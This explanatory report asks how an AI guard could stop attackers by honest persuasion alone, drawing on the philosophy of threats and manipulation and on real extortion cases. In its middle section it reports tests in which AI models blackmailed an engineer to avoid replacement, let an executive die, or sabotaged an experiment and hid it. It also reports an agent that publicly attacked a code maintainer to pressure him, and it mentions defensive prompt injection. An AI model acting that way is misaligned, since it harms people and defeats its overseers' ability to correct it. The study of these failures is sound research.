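# Persuading attackers and bystanders: what an AI can do without coercion or manipulation, and how well it works

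## What does it mean to defend by persuasion alone?

Defence by persuasion means trying to stop an attack by giving the people involved honest reasons to stop it, without force, threats or tricks. In this report, an attacker is any person, group or AI agent that is harming, or preparing to harm, someone who has not consented. Police negotiators, outreach workers and administrators who put warning notices on login screens all use some form of persuasion on human attackers, usually alongside other means. It matters for AI because companies now put AI systems in jobs where they meet attackers, and at least one large developer trains its systems never to deceive or manipulate anyone.

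### A hospital at night

Suppose an AI system guards a hospital's computer network. It runs on a language model, a program that developers train first to predict what comes next in very large amounts of text, and then to follow instructions. The model can respond to a question or task in prose or working code.

One night an extortionist opens a chat with the guard and threatens to publish patient records unless the hospital pays. He also writes to the night-shift technician and asks her for a password. Meanwhile he releases an AI agent to break in. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools such as a browser or a command line to take many steps without a person approving each one. It chooses each step based on the result of the last.

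The guard will not harm, coerce or manipulate anyone, including the extortionist. A bystander here is someone who is neither attacker nor target but whose action or inaction affects the attack. The technician is a bystander because the attacker needs her help.

AI already plays a part in real attacks. *AI is on both sides of the firewall* (Lewis, 2026) describes how it exposes hospitals to intrusions and data risks. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) documents what the security company Sysdig considers the first extortion attack that a language model ran from end to end. The agent broke into a company's database server, encrypted 1,342 configuration items and left a ransom note. It never saved the key, so the victim could not have recovered the data even by paying. *3AM Hits European Schools* (Baciu) investigates an attack in which a person carried out some parts by hand and an agent ran others.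 The attackers struck a British school estate in September 2026 and took financial data, according to *3AM Ransomware Used Human-AI Hybrid Tactics in UK School Estate Compro* (Coker, 2026).

### Six ways to influence what someone does

The extortionist has more ways of working on people than the guard does. The hospital case supplies an example of each.

| Kind of influence | How it works | Example |
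|---|---|---|
| Force | Moves or confines a body, whatever its owner decides | An accomplice pulls the technician from her chair and uses her unlocked terminal |
| Coercion | Threatens to make someone worse off than a relevant baseline if they do not act | The extortionist says he will publish patient records unless the hospital pays |
| Deception | Intentionally causes a false belief, by a lie or by other means | He tells the technician that he works for the hospital's software supplier |
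| Manipulation | Works by trickery, by improper pressure or by impairing someone's response to reasons | He writes every two minutes that her colleagues will blame her for the outage, until she is too rattled to check |
| Incentive | Offers to make someone better off if they act | He offers her 5,000 euros for the password |
| Rational persuasion | Offers reasons and evidence that the speaker believes to be true and relevant | The guard tells her that the supplier has no job open tonight and gives her the number on the contract, so that she can ring and ask |

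Force gives the technician no choice, while a threat works only if she chooses to comply. Kiener, in *Coercion*, treats both as coercion, one physical and the other "volitional", though it is simpler to call the first "force" and the second "coercion". The same article distinguishes threats from offers by whether the proposal would make the person worse off or better off. The baseline for that comparison is hard to define, and the difference between a warning and a threat depends on it.

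The philosopher Joseph Raz, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), held that coercion interferes with a person's options, while manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". A robber's victim may reason perfectly well, but the robber has left her nothing good to choose. The technician who gives up the password because she feels guilty and harried still had a good option, which was to ring the supplier.

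Philosophers disagree about how to define manipulation, and the definition affects what the guard may do. On some accounts, deception is a form of manipulation, so a guard that may not manipulate may not lie either. *Manipulation* (Todd, 2013) gives reason to doubt that all deception is manipulation. In its example, a man at a fork in the road earns a dollar for every car that reaches Minsk, so he sends drivers there when they ask the way to Pinsk. He has deceived them, but it sounds odd to say that he has manipulated them. A guard that sends an intruder to the wrong server might likewise be deceiving without manipulating.

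The rule allows incentives, but they are not persuasion. The guard could offer to pay the extortionist without harming, coercing or manipulating him. The extortionist would then stop because he had got what he came for, and the payment would be a poor defence if it encouraged him to come back.

Rational persuasion can include appeals to emotion. In its published constitution for the language model Claude, Anthropic limits Claude to legitimate means of changing minds: evidence, demonstrations, sound arguments, and appeals to emotion or self-interest that are "accurate and relevant". A guard under such a rule may tell the extortionist that there are children in intensive care, if there are, but it may not invent a dying child or dwell on a real one to exploit a weakness it has noticed in him.

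### Dissuading, deterring and blocking

An attacker has been dissuaded when he gives up because his beliefs or wants have changed. Deterrence is the kind of dissuasion that works by making him expect the attack to fail or to have bad consequences for him. If the guard truthfully tells the extortionist that the hospital has clean backups and will be running again by six, it is trying to deter him. If it tells him whom the attack will hurt, it is trying to dissuade him in another way. If the guard instead blocks him by resetting a password or closing a connection, he wants the money as much as before but cannot get in.

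The guard's rule doesn't forbid blocking, and any sensible hospital would want a lot of it. This section considers persuasion by itself to find out what it contributes, and what the guard can still do when the technical defences have failed. In practice, persuasion and blocking depend on each other. The message about backups deters only if the backups exist. And when an intruder sees a warning, finds his access blocked and leaves, it's impossible to tell from the log alone whether he left because of the warning or the block.

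A real hospital case shows how fine these distinctions get. In September 2020, extortionists locked 30 servers at Düsseldorf University Hospital. They seem to have done so by mistake, since the ransom note was addressed to Heinrich Heine University, with which the hospital is affiliated, according to CCDCOE's *German hospital ransomware attack (2020)*. Police contacted the attackers and told them that they had hit a hospital and were endangering patients. The attackers then dropped their demand and handed over the key, as SecurityWeek reported. This is a clear example of a true statement ending an extortion attempt, but it does not show why the statement worked, and nobody could ask the attackers because they broke off contact. They allegedly had not known that they were hitting an emergency clinic (Fortune, 2020), so they may have been appalled. They may also have feared a homicide investigation,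 in which case the same statement deterred them.

The key also did not undo what had already happened. An ambulance had taken a woman in a life-threatening condition to Wuppertal, about 32 kilometres away. Doctors there began treating her an hour late, and she died. Prosecutors opened an investigation into suspected negligent manslaughter.

### Who is attacking

"Does persuasion work?" has no single answer, because attackers differ in what would have to change before they stopped.

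Some attackers act on impulse. A hospital porter sacked in the afternoon, for example, might find at midnight that his login still works and start deleting the staff rota. He has no plan for an argument to refute. His anger may not last, so he may need fifteen minutes and someone civil to talk to.

Other attackers are ambivalent. The extortionist might have a junior partner who needs the money but has never liked the idea of attacking hospitals. She already sees some of the reasons against the attack, and an honest message could persuade her by making one of them vivid or by showing her a way out.

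The extortionist has a settled aim. He has spent weeks on this hospital, he knows that patients may suffer, and he has an answer ready for anyone who says so. To persuade him to stop, the guard would have to change a belief his plan depends on, such as his belief that the hospital will pay. The guard may do better to leave him alone and talk to the technician.

AI agents acting for someone else fit none of these descriptions well. The agent's task comes from an operator who may be asleep while it runs, so a message can reach the agent without reaching the person who wants the attack. Ordinary setbacks do little to slow such an agent. The one Clark studied went from a failed login to a working fix in 31 seconds. But it also read free text on the target system and acted on what the text meant, repeatedly, in sessions weeks apart. An agent could therefore be hard to stop with technical barriers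 but fairly easy to influence with text. This makes it possible to try defensive prompt injection, in which a defender places text in a system so that an attacking agent reads it and stops, stalls or changes course.

An overall success rate can be misleading because it depends on the mix of attackers. If nine of ten intruders in a year are angry ex-employees and the tenth is an extortionist, a calm message that turns away all nine ex-employees gives the guard a 90 per cent success rate, even if it has no effect on the extortionist.

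Most of the worry concerns attackers like him, so "determined" needs a fixed definition. A determined attacker has prepared, has a settled aim, and continues after the first obstacle or objection. The porter had not prepared, and so does not meet this definition. The Düsseldorf attackers had prepared and had an aim, but they gave way at the first objection, so they were not determined against that hospital. They may well have been determined as extortionists. DW reported that police later linked the attack to a network with at least 601 victims worldwide, and giving up one victim does not mean giving up extortion.

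The third part of the test defines determined attackers as those who carry on after the first objection, so by definition a first objection never stops them. The useful question is whether anything a defender says or does afterwards can. A study that counts how many people leave after one warning mostly measures how less determined people respond.

### Side constraints and the worry about handicap

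The guard's rule can be read as a strong preference, to be dropped when enough lives are at stake, or, more demandingly, as a side constraint, a limit on permissible means that holds even when breaking it would lead to better results. The term comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains it with an example in which W is about to kill X, Y and Z, and A can prevent this only by killing B, who has done nothing. Nozick holds that A may not kill B. The constraint limits what A may do without giving A the goal of minimizing killings, since that goal would require A to kill one person to save three.

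Many people find this paradoxical. If killing is wrong because its results are so bad, and three killings have worse results than one, then it seems wrong to forbid the one killing that would prevent the three. Nozick rejected the premise that killing is wrong because of its results. He argued that each person has only one life to lead, and that the gains of X, Y and Z do not compensate B for losing his. Killing B for their sake treats him as available for use. In a footnote, Nozick left open whether constraints are absolute or may be violated to avoid "catastrophic moral horror".

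The guard's rule is stricter than Nozick's in one respect, because it also protects attackers. Nozick's central example is a ban on *unprovoked* killing, and he thought that people may enforce their rights against those who violate them. Unlike B, the extortionist is not innocent, so someone could accept Nozick's whole argument and still think that the extortionist has no complaint if the guard frightens or tricks him. Sparing attackers therefore needs a separate justification.

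The rule also puts the guard at a disadvantage. The extortionist can try all six kinds of influence on the technician within ten minutes, while the guard must answer with true statements. It cannot tell the extortionist that the police have traced him unless they have. If he knows the rule, he also knows which tactics the guard won't use.

States have faced the same complaint. In *Public Committee Against Torture v. Israel*, decided in 1999, the Israeli Supreme Court ruled that the country's internal security service had no authority to shake suspects, hold them in painful positions or deprive them of sleep to break them. The government had cited the case of a suspect who knows where a bomb is about to go off. The court accepted that a democracy must sometimes fight "with one hand tied behind its back", but said it still has the upper hand because the rule of law strengthens it. Justice Kedmi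 agreed that the methods were illegal but could not accept that the state should be helpless when a bomb was about to explode. He proposed suspending the judgment for a year so that the Attorney-General could approve exceptional methods in such emergencies. The majority's limit was softer than a side constraint, because it left parliament free to consider authorising physical means and let an investigator who had used them plead necessity at trial.

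The court gave no evidence that restraint makes a state stronger, and on its own the claim sounds like a rationalization for restraint already chosen. The argument is more definite for an AI system. Anthropic's constitution points out that Claude talks with so many people that it is in "an unusually repeated game", where a lie that looks justified at the time can damage trust in everything the model says later. An AI guard that never bluffs therefore has a chance of being believed when it says something urgent and true.

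That benefit depends on the listener knowing the guard's record. The technician has worked beside it for months and can check what it tells her with one phone call. The extortionist met it ten minutes ago, assumes that everyone in his line of business lies, and has no reason to think a hospital's software is different.

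## When does a warning become a threat?

The extortionist may not believe the guard, but the guard can still write to him, and it has to choose its words. It might send any of these:

- "This data is backed up, so you will gain nothing."
- "Intrusions here are reported to the police."
- "Stop or I will report you."
- "Stop or I will publish your name."
- "Stop and I will not report you."

A guard that may not coerce anyone needs to know which of these statements are threats, and their grammar is not a reliable way to tell. Most modern work on the question starts from Robert Nozick's essay "Coercion" (1969).

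### Worse off than what?

An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on coercion simplifies Nozick's conditions for one party, P, coercing another, Q. P wants to keep Q from doing something, and tells Q that if Q does it, P will bring about a consequence that makes doing it less attractive than not doing it. Q believes this and holds back, at least partly to avoid the consequence. If Q does it anyway, P has only attempted coercion. That hardly helps the guard, since a rule against coercion would be odd if it allowed every threat that failed.

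In both threats and offers, P says that something will happen if and only if Q acts in a certain way. The current entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a robber and a drug company could each propose "your money or your life". A proposal is a threat if the outcome Q likes less is worse for Q than a baseline, meaning how things would otherwise go, and an offer if it isn't. The robber is making a threat because a passer-by who keeps her purse normally comes to no harm, so refusing him would leave her worse off than the baseline. A travel agent is making an offer because a customer who doesn't pay gets no holiday, but nobody was going to give her one free.

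Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events". "Expected" can mean either predicted or morally required. In one of his examples, an owner who regularly beats his slave proposes to skip a beating if the slave does as he asks. This is an offer if the baseline is what the slave predicts, but a threat if it is how the owner ought to treat him, and "threat" is surely the right answer. Nozick's solution was to use the baseline the recipient prefers when the predicted and moral baselines differ.

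This gives the right result for the slave but an awkward one for the extortionist. Suppose he has robbed a dozen hospitals, nobody has ever reported him, and he predicts that nobody will this time. Morally, somebody should. He prefers the predicted baseline, so on Nozick's rule a guard that proposes to report him is threatening him, because he has always escaped being reported before.

The rule has other problems. Michael Gorr asked why the recipient's preferences should matter only when the baselines diverge, and thought they should always matter. But on that view, an employer who proposed to sack a shirking worker would be coercing him, because the worker would prefer to be paid without working. Harry Frankfurt objected to the predicted baseline. When a merchant raises his prices, his customers do worse than they expected, but he has only made them a poorer offer, as a 2026 university handout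 on Frankfurt explains.

Alan Wertheimer's book *Coercion* (1987) gives the best-known account that uses a moral baseline. On this account, a proposal is a threat if the speaker would make the recipient worse off than he ought to be, which usually means violating his rights. A second test is whether the recipient had any reasonable choice but to give in. Someone threatened with a beating might have no reasonable choice but to sign a contract, but perhaps could still reasonably refuse to commit a murder. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Wertheimer let the choice of baseline depend on what is at issue.

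On Wertheimer's account, the guard can propose to report the extortionist without threatening him, because the extortionist has no right to go unreported. But then nobody can say whether a proposal is coercive without first settling who has a right to what. David Zimmerman raised this problem in *Coercive Wage Offers* (1981). People think coercion is wrong because it undermines freedom. If we have to know that an act is wrong before we can call it coercive, then calling it coercive can't explain why it is wrong.

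### The guard's five sentences

| Sentence | Nozick | Wertheimer | Ordinary description |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This data is backed up, so you will gain nothing" | No threat | No threat | Information |
| "Intrusions here are reported to the police" | Warning, if the hospital has its own reasons to report | No threat, whatever the hospital's reasons | Warning |
| "Stop or I will report you" | Threat, if he could otherwise expect to get away | No threat, because he has no right to get away | Threat of a lawful consequence |
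| "Stop or I will publish your name" | Threat | Threat only if publication would wrong him | Blackmail, or something very like it |
| "Stop and I will not report you" | Offer if he expects a report anyway, otherwise a threat | Offer | Offer of leniency |

The sentence about backups contains no proposal, so it isn't a threat on either account. It may still be false. Backups let the hospital restore the files the extortionist has locked, but they don't stop him from publishing the patient records he has copied, which is what he says he will do. An honest guard would have to make a narrower claim, such as that locking the servers won't keep the hospital down for long.

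The sentence "Intrusions here are reported to the police" doesn't specify who reports them. If an outside security firm reports every intrusion, the guard is describing what other people will do. But the guard is making a threat, despite the impersonal wording, if it decides case by case whether to report and intends to base that decision on how the extortionist behaves.

"Stop or I will report you" and "stop and I will not report you" describe the same bargain, in which the guard reports the attacker to the police only if he carries on. The second version just doesn't mention what happens if he does. Whatever the guard's tone, either version is an offer of leniency if it normally reports everyone, and a threat if it normally reports no one. Judging by what normally happens and judging by what should happen give different answers when the attacker expects to get away with something he shouldn't,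 which is presumably common in extortion.

The guard also may not be able to keep its promise of silence. If the law requires the hospital to report the break-in, the guard is either lying or promising to help break the law. The deal also does nothing for the patients whose records the intruder copied.

Publishing his name is the hardest case. Nozick would call it a threat, since hospitals don't normally publish the names of intruders. For Wertheimer, it depends on whether publication would violate a right, and perhaps it wouldn't if the name is already in a public court record. But blackmailers also say "do as I say or I will expose you", and the disclosure they threaten is often legal. Someone might refuse to call this blackmail because the guard is only asking the man to stop committing a crime, not to pay money, but the method is the same. The guard's only reason to publish the name is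 to frighten him, whereas the hospital would have reason to call the police even if he had already left.

### When the speaker controls the outcome

Anderson's *On the Immorality of Threatening* explains the difference between a warning and a threat with an example. N plans to beat M up if M does a certain thing. L, who has no part in the plan, finds out and warns M. The warning puts heavy pressure on M's choice, but it probably does M a great favour, because the danger already existed. If L had instead threatened to beat M up himself, his announcement would have created the danger.

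A false warning is still different from a false threat. Someone who invents a story about N's plans has deceived M, but someone who says he will attack M himself may have committed an assault, even if he never meant to do it. Anderson compares the first to theft by fraud and the second to robbery. So the guard deceives the extortionist if it falsely says that the police have traced him, and both deceives and threatens him if it falsely says that it will wipe his servers.

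Automating the police report does not by itself make the guard's statement a warning rather than a threat. Suppose the hospital sets up its system so that every intrusion sends a report within a minute. The guard then states a fact when it mentions the police, but so does a robber who wires a gun to fire unless the cashier opens the till and then tells her about it. The robber is still threatening her because he chose to create the danger, even if he did so a week earlier.

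The hospital and the robber set up the machine for different reasons. In Nozick's full account, part of a threatener's reason for attaching the consequence is to make the unwanted choice worse. The robber has no other reason for his gun. The hospital wants the police to catch whoever did this, and may have a legal duty to tell them. A fair test is whether the speaker would bring about the consequence even with no hope of influencing the listener. If so, the speaker can mention it as a warning.

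Motives are often mixed. A hospital, for example, may report intruders both to catch them and to deter others. The test also leaves the guard with less leverage. Once the extortionist is inside and the report is on its way, stopping the attack won't cancel it. He may still want to avoid further charges, but "stop or I will report you" would have given him a simpler reason to leave.

### Coercion that is justified

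Many people will object that threatening an extortionist with the police is coercion, and that there is nothing wrong with it. Kant held a similar view. According to the older encyclopedia entry, he saw coercion as a hindrance to freedom that the law may use against someone who is hindering the freedom of others.

Wertheimer's account makes it hard to say that the state's threats are coercive but justified. If a thief has no right to escape prison, a state that threatens him with prison isn't coercing him, so there is no coercion to justify. That seems wrong, since criminal law is a standard example of coercion. Anderson avoids the difficulty by arguing that threats are troubling because of the power behind them. A credible threat relies on the ability to hurt someone who can't easily avoid the harm or retaliate. Anyone who uses that power, including the state, owes a justification, though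 it may be easy to give. This account also helps explain blackmail, because it allows a threat to be wrong even when carrying it out would be permissible.

The reply is a good defence of the police, who can claim public authority when they warn a violent group of a crackdown if the shootings continue, as in focused deterrence. But the guard's rule forbids coercion even when it is justified. Its operators could add an exception, but the guard would then have to judge, during an attack and from a chat window and some logs, whether it has identified the right person and whether that person deserves to be coerced. According to the same entry, Aquinas reserved the power to coerce for the people as a whole or a public official and denied it to private persons, and an AI system employed by a hospital looks more like a private person. Whether an attacker forfeits protection against coercion is a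 separate dispute.

Under a strict rule, the guard can do fairly well without threats. It can routinely report intrusions, truthfully say that it does so, and refuse to bargain over the report, but it can't use the man's name to pressure him.

### Models that resorted to blackmail

AI models had the chance to threaten people with exposure in simulations that Anthropic made public in 2025. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) describes how Anthropic placed its model Claude Opus 4 inside a fictional company and gave it access to internal emails. The emails showed that the company was about to replace the model and that the engineer behind the decision was having an affair. The researchers encouraged the model to consider the long-term consequences of its responses. It could accept replacement or threaten to reveal the affair.

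In June 2025 Anthropic reported tests of 16 models from several developers. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96 per cent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. In a more extreme scenario, which Anthropic called "extremely contrived", most of the models were willing to cancel an emergency alert and let an executive die.

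The engineer wasn't attacking anyone, so these were not acts of defence. They were threats by Nozick's test, because the engineer would not have been exposed in the normal course of events. They were also threats by Wertheimer's test if the engineer had a right to privacy.

The researchers said that they had forced the models into "binary choices between failure and harm", so the percentages are weak evidence of how often a model working in an ordinary office would blackmail anyone. But the experiment is relevant to a guard restricted to honest means, because those means will sometimes fail. In one version, a colleague in the story had already argued against the shutdown without success.

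Anthropic later published a study of why the models had behaved this way. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) quote a model that called blackmail "an ethical gray area" and went ahead because its goal was important. They think the main cause was that Claude 4's safety training consisted almost entirely of conversations in which the model had no tools. When the model was placed in an office with an email account, it seems to have treated the situation as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in such stories often do.

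They then tried several remedies on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it misbehaved in tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining similar temptations lowered the rate only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and with more such examples to about 1 per cent. Conversations in which the AI advised *users* on their own ethical dilemmas worked equally well with about a twenty-eighth of the text. After that training, a model in the blackmail test considered its options, rejected the threat as coercion and accepted the shutdown.

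Later models did far better on the original test. Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was near zero, and Claude Opus 4.5's was 0 per cent. The Sonnet result is less reassuring because Anthropic had trained that model on scenarios much like the test, and it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. In a small replication reported in *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), models from several developers refused to blackmail under ordinary step-by-step prompting. By then the scenario had been public for about a year, and newer models may have been trained on descriptions of it, so a refusal in this scenario is weaker evidence than it would have been in 2025.

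Researchers still found other kinds of misconduct when they looked for them. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested newer models from six developers in simulations designed to bring out failures. In 19 of 20 runs of one simulation, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in an experiment it objected to, and in 11 of those runs it hid what it had done.

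In a case outside the laboratory, a maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used plotting library, rejected a code contribution from an autonomous AI agent. The agent then published an article attacking him personally to pressure him to accept the code. This doesn't fit Nozick's conditions neatly, because the agent harmed the maintainer without first warning that it would do so if he refused. The article would amount to a threat if the maintainer had reason to expect another one if he kept refusing.

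## When does persuasion become manipulation?

Suppose the guard gives up threats and writes to the extortionist that surgeons have postponed two operations tonight because of him. This is true, and the guard isn't proposing anything. But the guard wrote it to make the extortionist feel bad, and the extortionist could fairly ask whether that is manipulation.

Philosophers disagree about when persuasion becomes manipulation because they disagree about what manipulation is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy introduces the problem with the example of Irving, who has tried to change Tonya's mind by giving her reasons and failed. He could still charm her, exaggerate, nag, sulk, make her feel guilty or make her doubt her own judgement. Most people would call these tactics manipulation, though some work by tricking her and others by wearing her down. A good definition has to cover both kinds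 without counting every friendly gesture or emotional appeal as manipulation.

### Hidden influence

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum proposed an influential definition of manipulation in 2019. They define it as hidden influence, which the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This fits the extortionist who poses as the hospital's software supplier. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, notes that secrecy would also be a simple way to tell manipulation apart from coercion and persuasion, which both happen in the open (a robber wants his victim to notice the gun).

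Klenk still rejects the definition, because people also manipulate each other openly. The target of a guilt trip often knows exactly what is going on. *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle, 2021) gives the example of the "Daisy" advertisement from the 1964 American election, which showed a small child counting flowers just before a nuclear explosion, while a voice insinuated that Barry Goldwater was likely to start a nuclear war. This appeal to fear was open, yet the advertisement is a standard example of manipulation. Requiring only the manipulator's *intention* to be hidden doesn't help much, because a teenager who nags for a new phone makes no secret of what she wants.

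On a broader definition, manipulation is any influence that bypasses reason, whether or not anyone notices. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, objects that people routinely bypass each other's reason, for example when they smile at a clerk or dress up for a job interview. Even tone of voice would count, since "Go on, do as you said!" can be an order, a plea or a sneer, and the listener can tell which without being given an argument. By this definition, the guard would be manipulating the extortionist by being polite to him.

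### Failing to track reasons

On Moti Gorin's account, a person can manipulate someone with good arguments. In an example that Cohen quotes, Jacques believes that without God, life would be meaningless and he would have no reason to go on living. His cousin James, who stands to inherit his money, shows him the strongest arguments against God's existence. Jacques thinks them through, accepts them and kills himself. James surely manipulated him, even though Jacques made no error in reasoning.

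On Gorin's definition, A manipulates B into doing something if A influences B deliberately and without coercion, and one of these conditions also holds:

- A believes that B lacks sufficient reason to do it.
- A believes that B has sufficient reason, but that reason isn't what motivates A.
- B's sufficient reason does motivate A, but A deliberately gets B to act for some other reason.
- A uses means that don't reliably track reasons, such as background music chosen for its effect.

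Read literally, this would make much honest deterrence manipulation, which is difficult to believe. Suppose the guard wants the attack to stop for the patients' sake, and truthfully tells the extortionist that he risks prison. The guard meets the third condition, because it is trying to get him to act for a reason other than its own.

Another of Cohen's examples suggests what has gone wrong. Dina asks David whether she should go to a party, and he truthfully tells her that she would meet people useful to her career. He also hopes she will bring a friend he likes. Cohen thinks this is innocent because Dina asked, but that it would be manipulation if David sought her out, knowing that she was interested in him. Gorin's conditions don't explain why it matters who started the conversation. The guard's position is closer to the innocent version, since the extortionist opened the chat and almost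 certainly knows what a hospital's guard wants.

Massimo Renzo similarly thinks that manipulators exploit a person's ability to act on reasons to make her respond to them badly, which includes getting her to do the right thing for the wrong reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the difficulty with such accounts is specifying which reasons count. A true warning about prison helps the extortionist respond to a reason he has if self-interested reasons count, but gets him to act on the wrong reason if only moral ones do.

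### Tricks, pressure and mistakes

*Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) compares a manipulator to someone adjusting three levers in another person: belief, desire and emotion. Each lever has an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should match what a person thinks she has most reason to do. Emotions should suit the situation and make things stand out only as much as they matter. Manipulating someone means trying to move a lever away from its ideal setting. This explains how Iago can manipulate Othello with hints and red herrings, without telling an outright lie.

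Other philosophers have proposed similar accounts. Claudia Mills says a manipulator passes off bad reasons as good ones. Anne Barnhill also says that manipulation makes people fall short of ideals for belief, desire or emotion, but adds that they must do so in ways that are typically against their interests, or probably are in the case at hand.

For Noggle, the ideal settings are whatever the manipulator thinks they are. Lying also depends on the speaker's own beliefs, since a liar says what he himself disbelieves. It follows that a sincere racist who stirs up racial fear isn't manipulating anyone, because he thinks the fear is justified. Noggle accepts this result and adds that sincere racism may be worse than manipulation.

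Defining manipulation as trickery seems to leave out the teenager who nags for a phone, because she tricks no one. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described manipulation by pressure in 1986. In their example, a doctor makes it clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced and could still refuse, but he takes the drug because refusing would be awkward. This kind of pressure falls somewhere between persuasion and coercion. Pressure can't account for all manipulation either, because many tricks put no pressure on anyone.

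Noggle has since tried to unite the two in *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation*. He argues that manipulative pressure works only if the target acts akratically, meaning against her own judgement of what is best. His 2025 book defends this as the "Mistake Account", on which a trick induces a faulty belief or emotion, pressure induces a choice that the person herself thinks is wrong, and both are mistakes. The claim about pressure is doubtful. A father who buys an ice cream to end his child's nagging may have sensibly decided that ten quiet minutes are worth two euros. If so, he has made no mistake, but his child still seems to have manipulated him.

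### Carelessness and blurred edges

Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence. The manipulator wants a result and doesn't care whether the method shows the other person any reason for that result. This definition covers both open guilt trips and hidden tricks.

Cohen has a counterexample to Gorin that also seems to count against Klenk. Michael gives Rachel excellent advice: stop looking for a job and take a master's degree. He plans to do the same, but he knows that she compulsively does the opposite of whatever he does, so he hides his excitement by speaking in a flat voice. Cohen thinks Michael is manipulating her, even though he is taking great care to make sure she takes in a good reason.

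Cases like this lead Cohen to give up on a definition. In his 2025 book, he treats manipulation as a cluster concept with no sharp boundary, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. An act is more or less manipulative depending on features such as whether it exploits a weakness, lacks transparency, has effects the target doesn't want, or treats the target like a machine to be operated. None of these features is necessary for an act to be manipulative.

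This may well be how people use the word, but it's awkward for a guard that needs a yes-or-no answer. Cohen also counts many harmless acts as manipulation, such as soothing someone's insecurities so that a conversation goes better, and he denies that manipulation is typically bad. A guard that avoided everything Cohen calls manipulation couldn't put a nervous caller at ease, so its rule needs a narrower definition or a threshold. The argument is continuing, with new papers by both Noggle and Cohen listed in the Journal of Practical Ethics' *Forthcoming Articles & Letters* (2026).

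### Nine techniques

The guard can't wait for philosophers to agree. The table shows when each of nine techniques would be manipulation on four of the accounts.

| Technique | Hidden influence | Trickery | Pressure | Carelessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapport and active listening | If he can't tell what it is for | If the guard fakes its interest | No | If it replaces reasons |
| Appeal to guilt | No | If the guilt is misplaced or excessive | If the guard keeps at it | If any guilt would do |
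| Vivid account of the victims | No | If it is false or distorted | If the guard keeps at it | If the only aim is to upset him |
| Appeal to fear | No | If it exaggerates the danger | If the guard keeps at it | If any fear would do |
| Choice of framing | Usually | If it misleads him | No | If the guard cares only that it works |
| Flattery | If he can't see the purpose | If it is insincere or irrelevant | No | Usually |
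| Repetition | No | If it distorts what he believes or feels | Yes, once it wears him down | Yes, once it adds no reason |
| Playing for time | If the guard disguises it | If the guard invents an excuse | If the aim is to exhaust him | If the guard ignores its effect on his judgement |
| Message tailored to a weakness | If he doesn't know what the guard knows | If the weakness is irrelevant to his choice | If he can't easily resist | Usually |

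Active listening is fairly easy to defend. If the guard accurately sums up what the extortionist has told it, he has good evidence that it has understood him. Flattery is harder to defend. *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark for manipulation by language models, includes winning trust through "excessive catering", a familiar sales technique, among its emotional strategies. Praise can be relevant, though. The guard could tell the extortionist that he is a good programmer if it is pointing out that he could earn a living legally.

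Some framing is unavoidable. A surgeon can say that 90 per cent of patients survive an operation or that 10 per cent die, and patients are apparently more likely to agree when they hear about survival. Defenders of deliberate framing argue that the surgeon has to say it one way or the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counters that passengers on a crowded train can't help bumping into each other, but that doesn't entitle a man to bump a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes. A speaker can reduce the problem by giving both figures, though one of them still has to come first.

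The guard can legitimately repeat an argument, because the extortionist may have missed something. By the twentieth time, the guard isn't giving him a new reason and can only be wearing him down. On the Mistake Account, this is manipulation even though the extortionist ought to stop. He still believes he should carry on, so if he quits from exhaustion, he acts against his own judgement.

Stalling an attacker can help him. According to Cohen, Noggle distinguishes honest emotional influence from manipulation by whether the speaker is trying to put the other person in a better or worse position to decide. The sacked porter will probably think more clearly once his anger has faded, so a slow conversation puts him in a better position. With the extortionist, the guard may only want to give the engineers time to lock him out. It can truthfully tell him that he will have an answer at four o'clock,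 but it can't pretend that the board is in a meeting.

The engineers change his situation without acting on his mind, and some philosophers call that manipulation too. In a case from Joel Rudinow, a psychiatric clinic refuses to admit a man called Smith. He climbs a water tower, the police talk him down, and the clinic then has little choice but to admit him. Noggle prefers a different word for what Smith does to the clinic, and compares it to herding cattle rather than riding a horse. If changing someone's options were enough to count as manipulation, the guard would break its rule whenever it closed a connection.

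Whether tailoring a message is manipulative depends on what the guard tailors it to. If the extortionist thinks that insurance will cover all the damage, the guard can address that belief directly. In Noggle's example of manipulative tailoring, Jack and Jill are deciding whose family to visit over the holidays, and Jack reminds Jill that she may lose her job so that she will be too anxious to stand up to him. A guard would be doing the same if, knowing that the extortionist was terrified of illness, it brought up his health whenever he asked for money.

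### When guilt and fear are fitting

The message about the postponed operations is meant to make the extortionist feel guilty, but he has done something to feel guilty about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that a guilt trip might not be manipulation if the target plans to do something seriously immoral. Noggle's account explains why. There is an ideal level of guilt, and a man who is locking a hospital's servers should feel some. If he feels none, a message that makes him feel guilty brings him closer to that ideal. Noggle says the same about someone who describes starving children in vivid detail so that the listener will give their suffering its proper weight.

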